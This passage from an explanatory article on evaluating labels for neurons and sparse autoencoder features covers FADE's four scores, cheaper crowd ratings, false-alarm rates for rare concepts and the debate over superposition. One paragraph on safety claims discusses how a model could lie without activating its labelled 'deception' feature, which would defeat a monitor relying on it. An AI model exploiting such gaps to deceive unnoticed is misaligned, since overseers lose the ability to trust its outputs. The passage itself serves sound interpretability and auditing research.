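Researchers can often improve a label that fails. If the neuron responds to the question about small claims courts but not to the remark about a judge, "legal vocabulary in complaints" may be a better description. Researchers must then test the revised label on new inputs, because they chose it to fit the old ones.

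### Four scores instead of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, automated several of these steps. A language model writes texts for a label and judges whether other texts fit it, and the software calculates four scores:

- *Clarity* compares the unit's activations on texts written for the label with those on random texts.
- *Responsiveness* compares real texts that fit the label with real texts that don't, drawn from several activation levels.
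- *Purity* uses the same real texts to measure whether the strongest activations are only on texts that fit.
- *Faithfulness* measures whether steering the unit makes the concept more common in the model's output.

For clarity and responsiveness, let $A$ be the share of pairs in which the text that fits activates the unit more than the text that doesn't. The score is

$$|2A-1|$$

which is 0 when the label is no help and 1 when it separates the texts perfectly. A unit that is consistently *less* active on texts that fit also gets a high score, so the sign of the activation needs a separate check.

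For faithfulness, Puri and colleagues try several steering strengths. If $R_0$ is the share of outputs that contain the concept when the unit is off, and $R_{max}$ is the highest share at any strength, the score is

$$\frac{R_{max}-R_0}{1-R_0}$$

with a minimum of zero. If the concept appears in 5% of outputs with the unit off and in 24% at the best strength, the score is 0.2.

Separate scores can show what is wrong with a label. One feature in the study responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity because it was close enough to describe the real texts, but low on clarity because a language model asked to write about belts rarely produces that expression.

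The table compares four sources of labels for SAE features from Gemma 2 2B.

| Source of the label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Statistically distinctive words | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Vocabulary projection | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| The team's own input-based labels | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

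Labels from vocabulary projection scored highest on faithfulness and lowest on clarity, similar to the results of tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Neuronpedia's labels did little better overall than a simple word statistic. The team's own labels scored highest on the three measures other than faithfulness, but the team had used FADE to refine the prompts that produced them.

Puri and colleagues also scored Transluce's labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores did only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse on purity. Choosing labels by simulation score therefore did little to remove the misleading ones.

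Faithfulness is the least reliable of the four. It takes the best result from several strengths, so chance alone can push it above zero. Neurons in Gemma scored about 0.01 and SAE features about 0.17, but the team tested them differently. They scaled the highest activation found in a large dataset for features, but for neurons they multiplied whatever activation the neuron already had on a random text, which would often have been small. The team also acknowledges that the score works poorly for neurons that suppress a concept.

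### Cheaper ratings from people

Earlier crowd studies usually showed people only the examples that activated a neuron most. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labeled concept across a whole dataset. This metric passed both tests in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, but paying people to rate all 50,000 images for one label would cost about $600.

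The team reduced the cost in two ways. First, they chose images that were likely to affect the result. Let $a_i$ be the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $c_i$ the presence of the concept, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then the average of the products

$$a_i\,c_i$$

For a rare concept, most of these products are close to zero, and a few large ones determine the average. The team therefore uses SigLIP, an image model that takes little compute to run, to estimate $c_i$ in advance, and mostly picks images for which the product should be large. To correct for this when calculating the average, they give an image that was 20 times as likely to be picked as in a random sample a twentieth of the weight. This sampling method reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

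Second, they allowed for mistakes by the raters, who were wrong about 23% of the time. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a concept is in an image, and three raters all report seeing it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is really there are

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\left(\frac{0.77}{0.23}\right)^3\approx2$$

or a probability of about 66%. If only two of the three report it, the probability is 15%. A majority vote would treat the concept as definitely present in both cases. Using these probabilities reduced the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three.

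Together, the two changes cut the study's cost from about $90,000 to $2,160, or $2.16 per label. The study compared five labeling methods on 100 neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. Oikarinen and Weng's Linear Explanations, which are weighted sums of concepts, did best overall, even when limited to one concept per neuron. This was probably because it was the only method designed to fit the whole activation range. Still, the best correlations were only about 0.2, so a label accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation.

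The comparison may favor Linear Explanations because the method learned its labels from SigLIP's guesses, and the study also used those guesses as the starting probabilities in Bayes' rule. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), gave results with and without these starting probabilities. Without them, Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead over the next method shrank from 0.029 to 0.021 for ResNet-50 and from 0.052 to 0.028 for the vision transformer. These leads are not much larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

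Two methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. One of them, MAIA, is an agent that can generate and edit images to test hypotheses. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that these methods relied too heavily on highly activating images and so produced labels that were too specific. They also note that their own approach covers only input-based labels, and that output-based ones would need a different kind of study.

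### How many examples does a test need?

Yan and colleagues calculated how far a measured score can be from the true one for several metrics besides accuracy. For a label's precision (which they call recall), the size of the dataset matters less than the number of inputs that fit the label. If there are $m$ of these, the measured precision is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the true value with a probability of at least $1-\delta$.

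Suppose one customer email in a thousand threatens legal action. A random sample of 10,000 emails will include about ten threats, and the formula gives a margin of 43 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes 738 threats, or about 738,000 random emails. A language model could produce 738 threats far more easily, but the guarantee would apply only to the kind of threats it writes, which may differ from those real customers write.

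When researchers test many units at once, unrelated ones can also pass by chance. Suppose that 200 of an SAE's 16,000 features are connected with legal threats, and that unrelated features pass the test 5% of the time. Even if all 200 pass, so will about 790 others, and about four-fifths of the features that pass will be unrelated to legal threats. According to *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), none of the usual checks, including automated scoring and steering, limits this share. The paper proposes a statistical method called knockoffs, which compares each feature with an artificial copy that has no connection of its own to the task. A feature counts as a discovery only if it does clearly better than its copy.

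### Why most alarms can be false

Rare concepts cause similar trouble for anyone who uses a unit as an alarm. Suppose the neuron labeled "threats of legal action" fires on 95% of emails that contain a threat and on 5% of those that don't. If one email in a thousand contains a threat, 100,000 emails would give these results:

| | Threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
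| Neuron is silent | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 1.9%, are correct. In a balanced test with 100 threats and 100 other emails, the same neuron would raise 95 correct alarms and five false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be correct. Many published scores come from balanced tests like this.

In a very similar simulation by Yan and colleagues, the concept occurs in one input in a thousand, and the neuron fires on 90% of the inputs that contain it and about 5% of the others. By their figures, only 1.8% of the inputs it fires on contain the concept, yet its accuracy is 95%. Accuracy also needed the fewest samples to measure well, so a researcher could easily get a precise but useless number.

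For half the alarms to be correct, the neuron would have to fire on fewer than one in a thousand of the emails without threats, instead of one in twenty. That is possible for some concepts. Arabic script was almost as rare as the threats, yet it made up 81% of the tokens that activated the Arabic-script feature, so the feature must have fired on no more than about 0.03% of other tokens.

A weak alarm can still be useful if a person or a more accurate classifier checks the emails it flags. An email that activates the neuron is about 19 times as likely to contain a threat as a random one, and the checker would read 5,090 emails instead of 100,000. But if the alarm automatically blocked customers' accounts, the company would block more than 50 innocent customers for each one who had made a threat.

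### Which tests does each use require?

Not every label needs all seven steps. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines explanations of automated decisions, such as the notices lenders send to people they turn down for credit. It argues that the choice of test needs its own justification, based partly on what the explanation is for. The choice of test for a neuron label needs the same kind of justification.

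| Use | What a wrong label leads to | Most important tests |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing for units to study | Wasted time | New text, the whole activation range |
| Steering | Unintended changes in the output | Steering on realistic prompts, with random units for comparison |
| Monitoring | Missed cases and false alarms | Near misses, and the false alarm rate on text from actual use |
| A claim that a model is safe | False reassurance | All seven steps, and a search for other units that represent the concept |

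Someone who wants to steer a model can use a neuron without knowing exactly which texts activate it, so a label that describes its effect on the output may be enough. For monitoring, that effect matters less. A neuron that fires reliably on threats would be good for detecting them even if switching it off changed nothing.

Safety claims are the hardest to support because they often depend on a unit being inactive. An auditor who argues that a model isn't lying because its "deception" feature is inactive has to show that the model can't lie without activating that feature. But another feature can take over part of a concept, as the missing "al-" tokens show. The auditor would also need many examples of the model actually lying. According to the formula for precision, a feature that fired on all of 738 known lies could still miss up to 5% of similar ones, and the formula doesn't cover lies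 of a different kind.

### Testing millions of labels

Thorough tests cost far more than the labels. EleutherAI expected to label 1.5 million features for about $1,300. Having people check those labels would cost $3.2 million at $2.16 each, or $900 million at $600 each. These prices are for rating images, and rating longer texts would take more time.

Automated judges are cheaper than human ones but less accurate. In *Beyond Top Activations*, scoring labels with SigLIP alone gave errors only about 15% larger than the human study. For text, Puri and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o judged not to contain a concept and on 79% of those it judged clearly to contain one. When a concept is rare, even a false positive rate of a few percent can produce more false positives than there are real cases.

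A practical compromise is to test a random sample of a collection's labels and save the full procedure for units someone intends to use. The sample gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong but doesn't show which ones.

Neither kind of test has a common standard. Puri and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the field had no widely accepted metrics for labels like these. Two papers from October 2025, *Circuit Insights* and *Semantic Regexes*, adopted FADE's four scores, but *Beyond Top Activations* used correlation and *Sparse Transformer* used a balanced test. Anyone who wants to compare labels from two collections will usually have to score both again.

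## Is the fault in the labels or in the neurons?

When a neuron's label fails these tests, the labeler may have had poor evidence, or the neuron may do so many unrelated things that no short description would fit it. By 2023, much of the field had accepted the second explanation and turned to SAE features. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that neurons are much easier to describe than people had concluded from their labels. If they are right, researchers could use better tools to fix the public collections of neuron labels, but otherwise many of those labels will stay unreliable however carefully people write them.

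### The case against neurons

In their one-layer language model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspected the cause was *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and needs to represent six concepts, and each concept activates a different pair of neurons.

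| Concept | Neurons that fire |
|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 and 2 |
| HTTP requests | 1 and 3 |
| Citations | 1 and 4 |
| Dialogue | 2 and 3 |
| Recipes | 2 and 4 |
| Chess | 3 and 4 |

The model can tell the six concepts apart as long as only one occurs at a time. If Korean text and chess occur together, all four neurons fire, just as they would for HTTP requests and recipes. Superposition therefore works well for concepts so rare that they seldom occur together.

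Neuron 1 fires on Korean text, HTTP requests and citations. These have nothing in common, and a different set of pairs would have worked just as well, so researchers can't learn anything from the mixture about how the model groups concepts. The label "Korean text" would cover only some of the neuron's firings. A list of all three concepts would be accurate, but someone who saw the neuron fire still wouldn't know which one was present. An SAE is supposed to solve this by recovering the six concepts from the combinations.

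Evidence from 2023 suggested that most neurons are hard to interpret. When a human rater scored the neurons of the one-layer model on a rubric with a maximum of 14, the median was 0. According to Cammarata, a score of 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. OpenAI's labeling project, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

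Bricken and colleagues also gave Claude a unit's description and asked whether a given token was one the unit promotes or a random one. Claude was right 74% of the time for SAE features and 58% for neurons. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in both cases.

Researchers still commonly cite superposition as a reason that explanations of single neurons can fail, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) do in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. *Darkness Visible* (2026) identifies 27 neurons in GPT-2 with a legible role in routing information, but classes about 3,040 others as entangled and recommends SAEs for those.

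### Mixed neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to unrelated things even when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen, one of which needs only two neurons and two concepts. If Korean text produces the activations (1, 1) and HTTP requests produce (1, −1), the first neuron fires on both, even though the two concepts lie at right angles and don't interfere with each other.

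Bricken and colleagues found another case by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable. To explain why, they imagined a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The model's text comes in four equally common kinds, each followed by its own token (A, B, C or D).

If the neuron fires only before A, the model predicts A perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is

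$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3\approx0.82$$

If the neuron fires before both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens, and the loss is

$$\ln 2\approx0.69$$

Training favors the lower loss, so the neuron comes to respond to both A and B. The correct label is "A or B", and an SAE couldn't separate the two because the model's activations are identical in both cases. Some polysemantic neurons therefore can't be split into separate meanings, because the model doesn't distinguish between them.

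### Cammarata's case for clean neurons

Cammarata worked on two of the projects that gave neurons their bad reputation, *Zoom In* and OpenAI's labeling project, and now believes researchers misread the evidence. *Zoom In* introduced superposition with a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

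The strongest evidence in Cammarata's essay comes from retraining InceptionV1, the image model in which *Zoom In* found curve detectors. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. The retrained model had the same size and training data, but it included architectural changes that other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn. In that model, 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

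Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, which larger networks divided among several neurons for particular kinds of car. Under superposition, one would expect the smaller networks to have more neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

This experiment is more informative than a comparison between an old model and a new one because the size and data stayed the same. It also suggests that better labels alone would not have made InceptionV1's last layer as legible as the retrained one. By Cammarata's account, architectural flaws overloaded the model's later layers, and weak tools then made them look even worse.

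For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. They count each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles":

- Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7% have two related jobs.
- About 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata explains the offshoots by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron grows new branches from old ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each addition is related to what the neuron already detected, whereas under superposition the mixture would be arbitrary.

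That would help people who study how networks learn more than it would help a labeler. The label "iy" does not fit "do it yourself", and someone who saw that phrase beside "Riyadh" would probably call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata could be right about neurons in general even if many of their published labels are wrong.

People are also good at finding connections after the fact, as the annotators did with random directions in BERT. Watching a neuron during training is a better check than reading its final examples, because the theory predicts that "iy" will appear before "diy". In a larger test, judges could rate how closely related the patterns in a set are, without knowing whether the set came from one neuron or several.

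### Goodfire's tests

In the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When the team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. From a starting loss of 2, that would be a rise of 0.058, which would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%.

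This result supports labels that describe only strong activations. It provides little evidence about superposition, because a network can be both sparse and mixed. In the table of six concepts, each concept activates only two of the four neurons, yet every neuron responds to three concepts.

Tigges and colleagues base their evidence about mixing on the circuits around each neuron. They traced which earlier neurons drove its activation in different texts and which later neurons used its output, then grouped the cases that worked in similar ways into what they call *modes*. Two texts with different topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, though the team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

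AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the team tested these in four ways:

- In *detection*, a judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- In *mode classification*, the judge sorted a neuron's firings into its modes.
- In *simulation*, the judge predicted the activation on each token, and the team put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that any simulation could have undone.
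- In *input synthesis*, a model wrote new text from the description. Some of it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison, so the 95% is less impressive than it sounds. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. If tornadoes accounted for 2% of its firings, leaving them out of the description would lower the score on a balanced test by at most one percentage point. Input synthesis has a similar weakness, since a description of one mode is enough to write text that activates the neuron.

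Simulation is a much harder test, similar to the stricter one OpenAI tried in 2023. However, the 73% is a share of the ceiling, which is the most damage a simulation could undo. If switching off a neuron did 10 units of damage and a simulation could undo at most 8, a score of 73% would mean that the simulation undid 5.8 units and left 4.2.

### Do Goodfire's results hold for other models?

inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within each family of dense models, which have no experts, the larger ones needed a smaller *share* of their neurons but a larger *number*. In Gemma 3, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read 286,000 of them to understand one prediction.

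Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when the count includes the one expert that runs on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. The model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough.

The router may make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly medical text to one expert, a neuron there can hardly respond to anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token itself.

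The router's filtering is a problem for claims about neurons in general, but not necessarily for labels. If a neuron receives only medical text, a medical label can stay accurate as long as the router behaves the same way on new text. This is another reason to ask, as testingthewaters did, which documents Goodfire used.

None of this tests Cammarata's 90% figure, because sparsity is not the same as the number of functions per neuron, but inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to test it.

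### Several triggers, one effect

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron that mixed two concepts in its output would add both whenever it fired. For example, if the vector pointed partly toward "John" and partly toward "stadium", the neuron would promote "stadium" in a passage about the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

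This is good evidence that many neurons look polysemantic only because researchers judged them by their inputs. The neuron that adds "John" in texts about password cracking and the Gospels is a clear example. But Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the J-lens, which describes every vector in tokens. If a neuron added "John" along with something with no characteristic word, the lens might show only "John", and researchers would count the neuron as monosemantic.

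They also addressed an older objection, that facts are spread over too many neurons for any one label to matter. Making a model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Someone investigating how a model knows that the Seine runs through Paris might therefore find neurons for France, rivers and capital cities, but none labeled with the fact itself.

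*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in MLP neurons. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. If this is right, researchers may need SAEs to read the residual stream even though they can read the neurons directly.

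### What counts as one job?

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how many weak activations a researcher counts and on what qualifies as "one thing". For example, the *Titanic* neuron responds strongly to the ship and more weakly to other things, including voyages in general and technologies of the period, such as steam engines. The table shows how many things the neuron would count as representing under different rules, assuming that voyages appear at medium strength and technology only at the weakest levels.

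| Activations counted | Jobs if each subject counts separately | Jobs if related subjects count as one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 1 |
| Strong and medium | 2 | 1 |
| All | 3 | 1 |

Cammarata examined some samples more closely and found that, counting only strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures. Liu and colleagues counted about five patterns per neuron, which may not conflict with this finding, since their labels sometimes split one pattern into several.

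The *Titanic* neuron also fires before the word "boat". The software missed this because it examined only earlier text. The software was clearly at fault, but it is still hard to say whether "the *Titanic*" and "the next word is boat" describe one function or two.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how easily a judge could distinguish a unit's examples from those of other units, for both neurons and transcoder features. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a small number of active features at a time. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples were top activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole activation range.

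Both sides are therefore partly right. Neurons respond mostly to one kind of input at their highest activations and to a mix of inputs at lower ones. How much this mixing matters depends on how much the model uses the lower activations. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a neuron's activation is above zero would need a much broader label for that neuron than its top examples suggest.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement since 2023 comes from better tools, because researchers changed the models, the tools and the standards at the same time. The InceptionV1 experiment shows that a change in the model can make neurons much clearer. But a single label from PRISM scored higher than OpenAI's label for the same GPT-2 XL neurons, which suggests that poor labeling caused part of the problem. The most useful experiment would be to run Goodfire's agents on GPT-2 XL and OpenAI's 2023 method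 on Qwen3-32B.

### Are neurons better than arbitrary directions?

In the BERT study, random directions looked as meaningful as coordinates of the residual stream, but it did not test MLP neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared MLP neurons with residual stream coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B.

The task was subject-verb agreement, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". The team looked for a circuit, a small set of units that is enough to produce the model's behavior. Let $m$ be the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. The *faithfulness* of a circuit $C$ is

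$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the result for the whole model, $m(C)$ is the result with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with all units fixed. If these are 5, 4.8 and 0, faithfulness is 0.96. The team also checked that the behavior disappeared when they fixed only the units in the circuit.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, so neurons did about as well as SAE features. Circuits built from coordinates of the MLP layers' output were about 100 times larger. The neurons and the output coordinates carry closely related information, since the output is a weighted sum of the neurons' vectors, but the neurons evidently divide this information in a way much closer to how the model uses it.

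Earlier studies that compared "neurons" with SAE features often used the output coordinates, so some of the evidence against neurons came from the wrong units.

Subject-verb agreement is a simple behavior, and the test sentences followed four templates. The team also found small sets of neurons that handle steps in a harder task, such as going from a city to its state to the state's capital, and could steer them to change the answer. Both results show that individual neurons affect the model's output, but not that a short label would describe a neuron's behavior on other text.

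### Why features need careful labels too

Even if superposition made neurons impossible to label, switching to SAE features would not solve the problem. Arora and colleagues point out that features suffer from *splitting* and *absorption*, which can make them polysemantic too. Claflin reports in *Feature Integration Spaces* that SAEs consistently fail to eliminate polysemanticity, even when they reconstruct activations accurately.

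Absorption leaves gaps in a feature that otherwise seems to match its label. Suppose an SAE has a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Their directions, $s$ and $w$, have length 1 and are at right angles. At the word "snake", the residual stream is $s+w$. The SAE could use both features, each with an activation of 1, for a total activation penalty of $2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty strength from the earlier example about reasoning.

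But training can also turn the "snake" feature toward

$$\frac{s+w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

which still has length 1. An activation of $\sqrt{2}$ on this feature alone reproduces $s+w$ exactly, and the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. The SAE saves effort by keeping the "starts with S" feature silent on "snake", because the other feature has absorbed that part of its job. An SAE that limits the number of active features has the same incentive, since one feature now does the work of two.

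The top examples would not reveal the gap, since they would all start with S. Testing the label on other S-words may not help much either. If the feature fails to fire on one S-word in fifty, a test of twenty has a 67% chance of missing the gap. A feature for deception could have similar gaps if the SAE had separate features for certain common lies.

Splitting also narrows what a feature covers. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 features, one of which seemed to fire on all text in base64, a code that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols. In an SAE with 4,096 features, three features covered base64. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third, whose pattern wasn't obvious at first, responded to base64 strings that encoded readable text. A labeler could reasonably have written "base64" for all three, but the label would have been too broad for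 each. In another of the team's SAEs, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

Features also depend on the training run that produced them. In 13 public transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found many "neuron features", whose weights closely match those of a single neuron. These features accounted for around half of feature activations in the later layers. A neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron, so it may seem cleaner partly because it leaves out weaker activations.

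The team also trained transcoders of different sizes, each twice with different random starts, to see which features appeared both times. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest.

| Features in the transcoder | Features with a close match in the other run | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

In the larger transcoder, about 98% of features had no close match, though the matched ones were active much more often than average. The label on an unmatched feature may be accurate, but it describes one of many ways to divide the layer. In the largest transcoder, more than half of the recurring features were not neuron features, so Shabalin and Piotrowski's conclusion that only neuron features recur across runs is too strong for that transcoder.

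Features do have an advantage for narrow concepts. The team looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature's top example contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron's almost never did. Yet the neurons' activations separated texts with the phrase from texts without it very well, scoring 0.988 where guessing would score 0.5. A researcher who saw only that score might have named a neuron after a phrase that was missing from the texts that activated it most. The gap may be smaller in mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, the match rate for neurons was 20.1%.

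Labels for both neurons and features also rely on the assumption that a direction in the model has one meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that makes a model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer toward one task but produce an unrelated task when added together. Since neurons and features both add a fixed vector at varying strength, a label that is right for a moderate activation could be wrong for a strong one. Hewitt searched for vectors that behave this way, so ordinary neurons and features may rarely do so. Researchers can test whether a unit does by steering with it at several strengths, including those it reaches on real text.
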